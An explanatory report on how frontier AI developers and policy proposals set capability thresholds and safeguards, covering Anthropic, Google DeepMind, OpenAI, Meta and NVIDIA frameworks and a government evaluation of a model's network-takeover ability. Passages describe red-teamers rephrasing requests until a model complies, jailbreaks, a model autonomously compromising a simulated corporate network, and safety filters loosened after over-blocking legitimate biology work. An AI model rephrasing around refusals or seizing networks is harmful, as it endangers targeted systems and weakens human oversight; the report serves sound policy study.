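# Industry proposals for testing frontier AI models: capability thresholds and protections tied to harm

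## Two ways to decide when an AI model needs safeguards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 these companies have published rules for testing their own models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and in 2026 several of them asked the US government to make testing compulsory. A compulsory rule must specify when safeguards become mandatory. It could use a capability threshold, which requires safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, or harm-linked protection, which requires them once someone has been harmed or a specific harmful use has been discovered.

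Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how far apart the two can be. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level puzzle; Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time. AISI also had it attack a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

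The network was a simulation, and the tests harmed nobody. Should the law have obliged Anthropic to do anything?

Anthropic acted on its own in keeping the model off the general market. Under the scheme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. A competitor with the same test results could have chosen differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic later asked for a government power to block dangerous releases, which it described as going "beyond what exists in current law".

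### Four possible triggers

The crudest way to decide whether a model needs safeguards is by its size, which lawmakers measure by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and extra obligations follow. A size rule is attractive because it requires no testing, and developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it. Under such a rule, Anthropic's duties would have depended only on the compute used in training, regardless of what AISI later found.

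*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on how to regulate, calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they focus on what regulators can measure, even when some of the risk lies elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governance might reach models after training, found that every compute rule it surveyed counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. AISI's results suggest that this omission matters. Mythos Preview got further through the simulated network when it could use more tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and it was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million. A rule based on training compute gives the model the same rating however many tokens it can use.

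Measured capability is a closer guide to danger, and most companies with a published policy already use it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A rule might, for example, require stronger protections once a model can take over a simulated corporate network unaided. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, so the rule's writers would have to decide beforehand whether one success is enough or three are needed. The choice of network matters just as much. AISI's had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm.

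Capability thresholds have a more basic problem that better test design would not fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that a capability threshold uses ability as a proxy for risk. It does not express how likely a harm is or how bad it would be.

Meta's framework, which METR quotes, tries to tie safeguards more closely to harm by setting risk levels according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe. Under this outcome-based threshold, AISI's scores would be evidence about whether, for example, a small criminal group could use Mythos Preview to shut down a chain of hospitals. AISI judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A single test report could therefore show that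 a model had met a capability threshold but leave it unclear whether the model had met a scenario threshold. Scenario thresholds are also still proxies for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they mostly capture whether a harm is possible, and often neglect outside circumstances such as the threat landscape.

A rule that takes effect only after harm has happened doesn't need a proxy for that harm, such as a test score. If this were the only trigger, a test score would not have obliged Anthropic to do anything in April 2026, and a duty to report, repair or pay would have begun with the first real break-in. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) favours a similar approach for everyday AI products such as chatbots, saying the law should address "outputs, not inputs" and deal with specific harms. The drawback is that someone must be harmed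 before the rule applies. How much this matters depends on the harm. A court can order compensation for a faulty product, but *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes some of the dangers from frontier models as potentially instantaneous or irreversible.

Thresholds based on size or scenarios are forms of the capability approach. Training compute is a rough stand-in for what a model can do, and scenarios help identify which abilities matter. Whether a threshold uses size, scenarios or capabilities directly, a duty can begin before anyone is harmed.

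### The terms used in testing

A capability evaluation systematically tests what a model can do, and AISI's work on Mythos Preview is a typical example. Good evaluators try to get a model's best performance, since an attacker would do the same. A model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a large one.

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models. AISI's collection of capture-the-flag puzzles is one example, and 73% is a score on its hardest level. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Within about a year, models went from solving none of those expert puzzles to solving most of them, and AISI expects that test networks without defences will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

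Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its protections fail, is less standardised. A tester might ask for attack code, be refused, claim to be teaching a security course, and keep rephrasing the request until the model complies. This finds weaknesses, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Testers therefore do not learn whether a user could have acted on the content, and they rarely check what the same user could have done with a web search.

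Answering this objection requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with only a search engine and 10 succeed, while 25 of another 100 succeed with a model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model could score high on a biology benchmark and still provide little uplift, for instance if the procedure is hard mainly because it requires a steady hand.

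A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Developers monitor for misuse, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or offer different levels of it. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic launched a three-tier access scheme in which security professionals apply for the level that suits their work and face fewer automatic blocks.

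Two further terms describe what the tests and safeguards add up to.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, limiting Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but did not reduce its hacking ability. Other risks also remained, such as a careless partner or a stolen copy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies often assess capability first and residual risk second. If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer examines it more closely and strengthens its protections, then judges whether the model with those protections is safe enough to release or train further.

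Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already make possible. If anyone can download a model that takes over weakly defended networks, a second model with the same skill adds little risk. This approach is reasonable for a single release, but the Forum warns that repeated releases can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds a small amount of risk and the total grows large without any single release crossing the threshold. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use different ones. Nor does low marginal risk show that a model's own safeguards work, since it may only mean that another model's safeguards are worse.

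### Company frameworks and policy proposals

The companies have written two kinds of document about when an AI model needs safeguards. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both tend to have "framework" in the title.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it applies. It binds only that company, which can rewrite it. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework", and the policy's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but outsiders who rely on a commitment have to check whether it is still in the current version.

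A policy proposal asks government for rules that would bind every developer within its scope. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, argues that the world needs more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, complained more bluntly that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, is also a policy proposal despite its name, and does not replace the company's own scaling policy.

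A proposal binds nobody, including its author, until a legislature acts. Outsiders may also doubt the author's motive. When Anthropic released its proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is a reason to look closely at whom each rule would cover, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

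State law has begun to combine the two kinds of document. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its framework can therefore break California law, even though it chose the contents itself. The national proposals of 2026 adopt this requirement and add to it.

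The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- September 2023 onwards: the first safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework late in the year.
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and METR counted four more signatories by December 2025.
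- 3 June 2026: OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It calls for a national law modelled on existing state laws and for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models.
- 10 June 2026: Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*. It combines legal duties for frontier developers with public investment in resilience against biological and cyber attacks.
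- 25 June 2026: Google's white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight for frontier models, and adapted versions of existing law for widely used AI.
- 14 July 2026: an essay by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a US standards body whose benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models.
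- 9 September 2026: OpenAI's call for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

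## How companies' own capability thresholds work

A company that uses capability thresholds has to decide in advance which abilities would concern it, how it would detect them and what it would do in response. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a policy that follows much the same steps, though their terms differ. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and its policy page still listed that version as current in early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older.

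### From a threat to a release decision

Companies start with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to such harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to make each one possible. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. Suppose its biologists concluded that amateurs usually fail to make a dangerous pathogen because they cannot work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The threshold would then concern a model's skill at diagnosing failed experiments, and a model that could only recite textbooks would not reach it. If the biologists were wrong about the obstacle, tests based on that threshold would measure the wrong skill.

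Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to the critical level. In these tests, it tries to give the model the extra tools and computing time that people who build on it later are likely to add. It also sets an alert threshold a little below the critical level, because models improve between assessments and a new version could otherwise pass the critical level before anyone tested it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts estimate how far it is from the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan, usually stronger safeguards. If the experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the company may reset the alert threshold instead.

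Companies must also judge how often to test. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company, and repeats it for a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion. It may skip the assessment for a small private release to trusted testers. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month interval, which the company lengthened in October 2024 after finding that it led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic now publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered.

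A model that crosses a threshold needs both security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the weights from theft, since anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, limit what customers can do with the model. Google DeepMind sets its security levels using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. DeepMind recommends level 2+ for models that reach its biology or cyber threshold. The plus sign means extra measures, such as background checks on staff with sensitive access, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something much more dangerous.

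Google DeepMind gives different reasons for choosing security level 2+ in biology and in cyber. In biology, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. In cyber, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defences to reduce the damage and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The cyber argument depends on defenders adapting quickly, which the company cannot establish by testing the model.

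At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before an external release. For a model past a critical level, that body also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. Google DeepMind does not require a finding of acceptable risk before its own staff use a model that has crossed a biology or cyber threshold, or before it develops the model further. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

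The last step is publication. With each new model, Anthropic issues a system card that reports test results. In its risk reports, it must discuss whether it has crossed any threshold and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Google DeepMind makes a narrower promise. It "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

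### The biology and cyber thresholds

The exact wording of a threshold determines which models it covers. The table lists the companies' biology and cyber thresholds, but not those for manipulation and AI research. For OpenAI, it gives the lower of two levels, called High.

| Company | Biology | Cyber | Safeguards required or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Novel weapons: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing them requires | None | Known weapons: filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, red teaming and security for the weights. Novel weapons: protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use |
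| Google DeepMind | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | The model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+, deployment safeguards, and a safety case before external release |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |

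The gap in Anthropic's row is odd, given how its own models perform. The policy now in force has no cyber threshold, so a model could take over AISI's simulated company network every time without crossing one. Anthropic tests for hacking skill anyway and restricts what users can do with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, reports that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This caused more false alarms, which the company was working to reduce. The scaling policy did not require Anthropic to make that choice, so it would not stop the company from reversing it.

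OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says a model at High could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one at Critical could open up unprecedented ones. Models at High need safeguards before deployment, and those at Critical also need them during development. This implies that work on a Critical model should stop if the safeguards are missing. When the framework appeared, however, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at Critical.

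That gap became important when OpenAI announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. OpenAI did not have to show that the new model had Critical capability before treating it as possible. Tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't, so a company that waited for proof of danger would often act late.

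### What the 2026 revisions changed

Google DeepMind's April revision mostly tightened its framework. The company added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. In biology, a model at this tier now has to pass a review of its residual risk before release, though Google DeepMind does not ask for a safety case. The company also introduced the level 2+ security standard.

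Anthropic loosened its promise to pause model development and deployment. Its first policy, in 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matched to a level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

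Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with something weaker. Anthropic now lists the measures it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately recommends a more ambitious set for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one of several developers does not remove the danger. But it also applies to any burdensome promise that competitors have not made, which leaves very little that a company could commit to alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

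Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead over everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Both promises cover only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could design a novel pathogen but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers would trigger neither. In all other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing".

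In return, the February rewrite gave outsiders more documentation, in the form of the risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and counted the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early.

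This change makes compliance easier to check, because it is much easier to tell whether a company published a report on time than whether its safeguards were "adequate". The drawback is that Anthropic's policy no longer contains a point at which a biological danger, by itself, obliges the company to stop.

### The biological threshold in practice

The companies agree most on biology. The Frontier Model Forum has described a core biological threshold that its members share. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, all set a threshold at a model that gives serious help to people with modest skills or means. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1. By June 2026 it was treating its strongest models as past CB-1, so the open question has been whether they have also reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

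Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but without any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon for them. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for such a specialist through the whole project, from design to deployment. The weapon must be capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. The comparison is with what the team could have done using only the best AI models of 2023, so a new model can cross the threshold even if the previous year's model was nearly as helpful.

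Anthropic adopted this definition on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Until then, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors. Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new version "strictly harder" to cross and therefore a weakening of the policy. He also rejected the premise that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that counts. His first point is hard to dispute, because replacing a world-leading specialist is certainly significant help, and a model can also help significantly without replacing anyone.

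In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The threshold's old wording, which Anthropic had replaced a few weeks earlier, described a very similar ability, so under that wording the company would have found it difficult to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

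In September, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". For Opus 5.5, it reasoned largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that the two models differed only modestly across its biological and chemical tests. It also found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these still limited the model's ability to take an expert's place. This is a reasonable way to assess a small upgrade, but any error in the Mythos 5.1 judgement would have carried over to Opus 5.5.

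Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Its system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which participants used the model to prepare technical reports. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was 8.4 days.

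The case that the model has not reached CB-2 rests on the quality of what the teams produced. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best-rated one overall came from a team that already had expertise in bacteriophages. Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment": it cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. A team that gets a poor plan in two days instead of three weeks has saved a lot of time, but it still needs a world-leading specialist to catch those mistakes.

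Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have counted as crossing it: "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

MCNAIR's reviewers, who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, raised a related difficulty. Anthropic's CB-2 assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive expert exercises, and the newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. The exercises take time to organise, and between the start of September and early November Anthropic released three models that needed a CB-2 judgement. As releases speed up, it will become more tempting to reason from the previous model, as Anthropic did with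 Opus 5.5.

Finding that a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold would have changed less than the attention to that question suggests. For such a model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, covering a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations on early detection with governments. By September it had already put "expanded biological safeguards" on Opus 5.5 and two earlier models without finding that any of them had crossed the threshold. The most demanding measure under CB-2 is security that would stop even well-resourced attackers, probably around RAND's level 4, but Anthropic lists this among the industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone.

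A company can also change its safeguards without changing the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells its strongest model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply to use it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. Most biologists using the model would have noticed this change more than any finding about CB-2. The company kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and other research that could also help an attacker.

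### Who writes, judges and revises the thresholds

A number chosen in advance would have settled Mowshowitz's question. Most of the policies in METR's comparison use capability thresholds, but xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Magic, which builds coding models, rely on benchmark scores. If a policy requires stronger safeguards above, say, 50% on a named test, anyone who can run the test can check whether the company complied.

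A benchmark score may not reflect the danger it is supposed to indicate, because the test is too easy or its questions have leaked into training data. Anthropic's early policy leaned toward using scores, with evaluations specified beforehand and a sixfold safety margin. The company dropped both in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that evaluation science could not yet support a precise margin. Since then it has asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This allows them to use better evidence and also gives them more discretion.

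Critics object to how much discretion companies have. The company that wants to release a model sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the threshold if the results are inconvenient. Even a team acting in good faith can misjudge a borderline result, because commercial pressure will make it easier to see reasons to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold yet.

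A model crosses Anthropic's recent threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

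Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a strong sign of that. The argument is coherent, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when the company's models were taking on more of its research.

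In November, Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, citing a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not settle the dispute, because the July wording concerns the overall pace of AI progress, and faster research does not translate directly into faster progress. But a reader who compared only the threshold's 2× with the estimate's 1.9 would have thought the two much closer than Anthropic did. Just over a week later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was criticising the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

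Outside checks on Anthropic's conclusions about its models are limited. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, but said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a second opinion on its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, written by its own model, Claude.

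Defenders of the companies reply that early thresholds had to be revisable because the science was immature, and Anthropic's changelog partly supports this. Under its first policy, in 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was a reason for much stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not warrant them, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A government that had written the 2023 version into law would have been enforcing a rule that Anthropic no longer thought was justified. Other revisions extended what the policies cover. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and Google DeepMind's new lower tier covers models that its framework would previously have missed.

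Immature science is a good reason for revising a threshold when the evidence changes, but not for letting a developer decide whether its own model has crossed it. If anything, it is a reason against letting the developer decide, because unclear evidence makes it easier for a developer to reach the conclusion it hopes for. Anthropic largely accepts this point. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

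## Thresholds based on likely outcomes and added risk

A capability threshold can require a company to act on an ability that gives attackers nothing new. If criminals can already buy a break-in to a corporate network cheaply, a model that performs the same break-in at a higher price would score well on a hacking test but make little difference to anyone's safety. Outcome-based thresholds are meant to account for this. The company describes a catastrophe, works out how someone could cause it, and requires safeguards only if its model would help them enough. The company therefore has to judge what attackers could do without the model, as well as test the model itself.

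### How Meta works back from a catastrophe

Meta built its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on this idea. The framework, which reached its second version on 7 April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It includes a harmful outcome only if it meets four conditions: there is a plausible route to it that Meta can simulate, the harm is catastrophic, the harm is immediate or irreparable, and the outcome is "net new". An outcome is net new if nobody could achieve it today, at that scale or cost, using existing tools without general-purpose AI. An attack that a small gang could already carry out with software bought online would not be net new, however destructive it was.

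For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios. In one, an attacker uses AI to break into an organisation whose security is typical of its kind, and causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. The attack must take much less money or time than it would without frontier AI. Meta then lists abilities the attacker would need from the model, such as mapping a complex network much faster than a professional. It withholds the detailed steps for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how realistic a scenario is.

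Testing for the main cyber scenarios begins with simple hacking puzzles. Meta scores them by pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and sets a threshold of 75% in any category. A model can reach that threshold with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches it as high risk and does not deploy the model until harder tests are complete.

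Meta's examples of results that would confirm the rating are a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software and the takeover of a realistic corporate network, at least once in ten attempts, without setting off any alarm. Claude Mythos Preview's three takeovers in AISI's tests would not have been enough to confirm the rating, because AISI did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

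Meta's main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The table shows the three risk levels based on this standard and how the responses differ from those in the first version of the framework, published in February 2025.

| Level | What puts a model there now | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
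|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Its further development could substantially contribute, or its deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting | Stop development while investigating the risk and possible safeguards | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable; deploy on the same terms as High |

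Meta assigns these levels to the model without its safeguards, then judges the residual risk separately. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a model that reached the high level before safeguards. The company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model in July.

That second judgement matters as much as the first, and Meta's framework gives an example of what might satisfy it. Its illustrative criterion for biology is that a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the dangerous requests in a set called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use jailbreaks. A model could meet both thresholds and still give unsafe answers to 60% of the jailbroken requests. Meta says it may require more of more capable models.

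The method fits loss of control less well. Meta treats the failure of a control mechanism, such as the ability to monitor a model, as the outcome to prevent. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody could foresee. The loss-of-control scenario adds little to one of Meta's first checks, an ordinary capability test of whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

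### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The test METR quoted in its comparison came from the first version of the framework and was much harder to meet. In that version, Meta (2025) placed a model at the critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* found this threshold ambiguous because it was unclear whether a model would qualify if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon. It also objected that a model had to have every enabling ability to cross the threshold, so a model that helped with one important step might not qualify. The second objection is serious because an attacker who already has a laboratory and a supplier may need help with only one step, and a model that provides that help makes the attack possible.

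Meta's framework also allowed the company to redraw a threshold after a model had crossed it. If a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe, which is a sensible check. But if it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and could then move the model down to the high level.

Meta's 2026 revision made the trigger easier to reach. A model now needs only to be a material factor, and "uniquely enable" remains in just one part of the critical level. The main cyber scenario, which in 2025 concerned a fully patched network protected by the best available security, now concerns security typical of the target. It therefore covers a hospital running old software, which the 2025 version would have excluded.

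In return, Meta softened the consequences. The critical level is no longer labeled "Stop", and work can now proceed at every level if the safeguards are good enough. At the high level, the label changed more than the policy did, since staff were also directed to reduce the risk to moderate under the 2025 version.

### Frameworks that start from the use

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, both begin with how a customer will use a model. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest score becomes the model's risk category. Object recognition is low risk when used to count stock in a shop but higher risk when used to identify surgical instruments.

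A frontier model starts with a score of 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined abilities, and a committee such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee must approve its risk assessment. NVIDIA can lower the score to 4 by testing the model for a well-defined use and then technically restricting it to that use. NVIDIA thus gets credit for restricting use, a safeguard that capability thresholds tend to leave out. Such restrictions work much less well for a model that anyone can download, and Simkin and colleagues accept that there are fewer ways to reduce risk in that case. This limitation matters for NVIDIA in particular, because NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B* (2026) describes a "frontier-scale" model with open weights. In 2025, the company had written that it was not developing frontier models.

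NVIDIA then scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for worse hazards, so the total runs from 1 to 64. A very unlikely hazard with the worst score on everything else gets 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16, as does a highly probable hazard with middling scores, at 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1). The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, so the first could be a pandemic and the second a recurring software fault. The scores are also less precise than they look. In NVIDIA's template, safeguards reduce the risk of disinformation from 49 to 5, but no combination of the published values produces 49.

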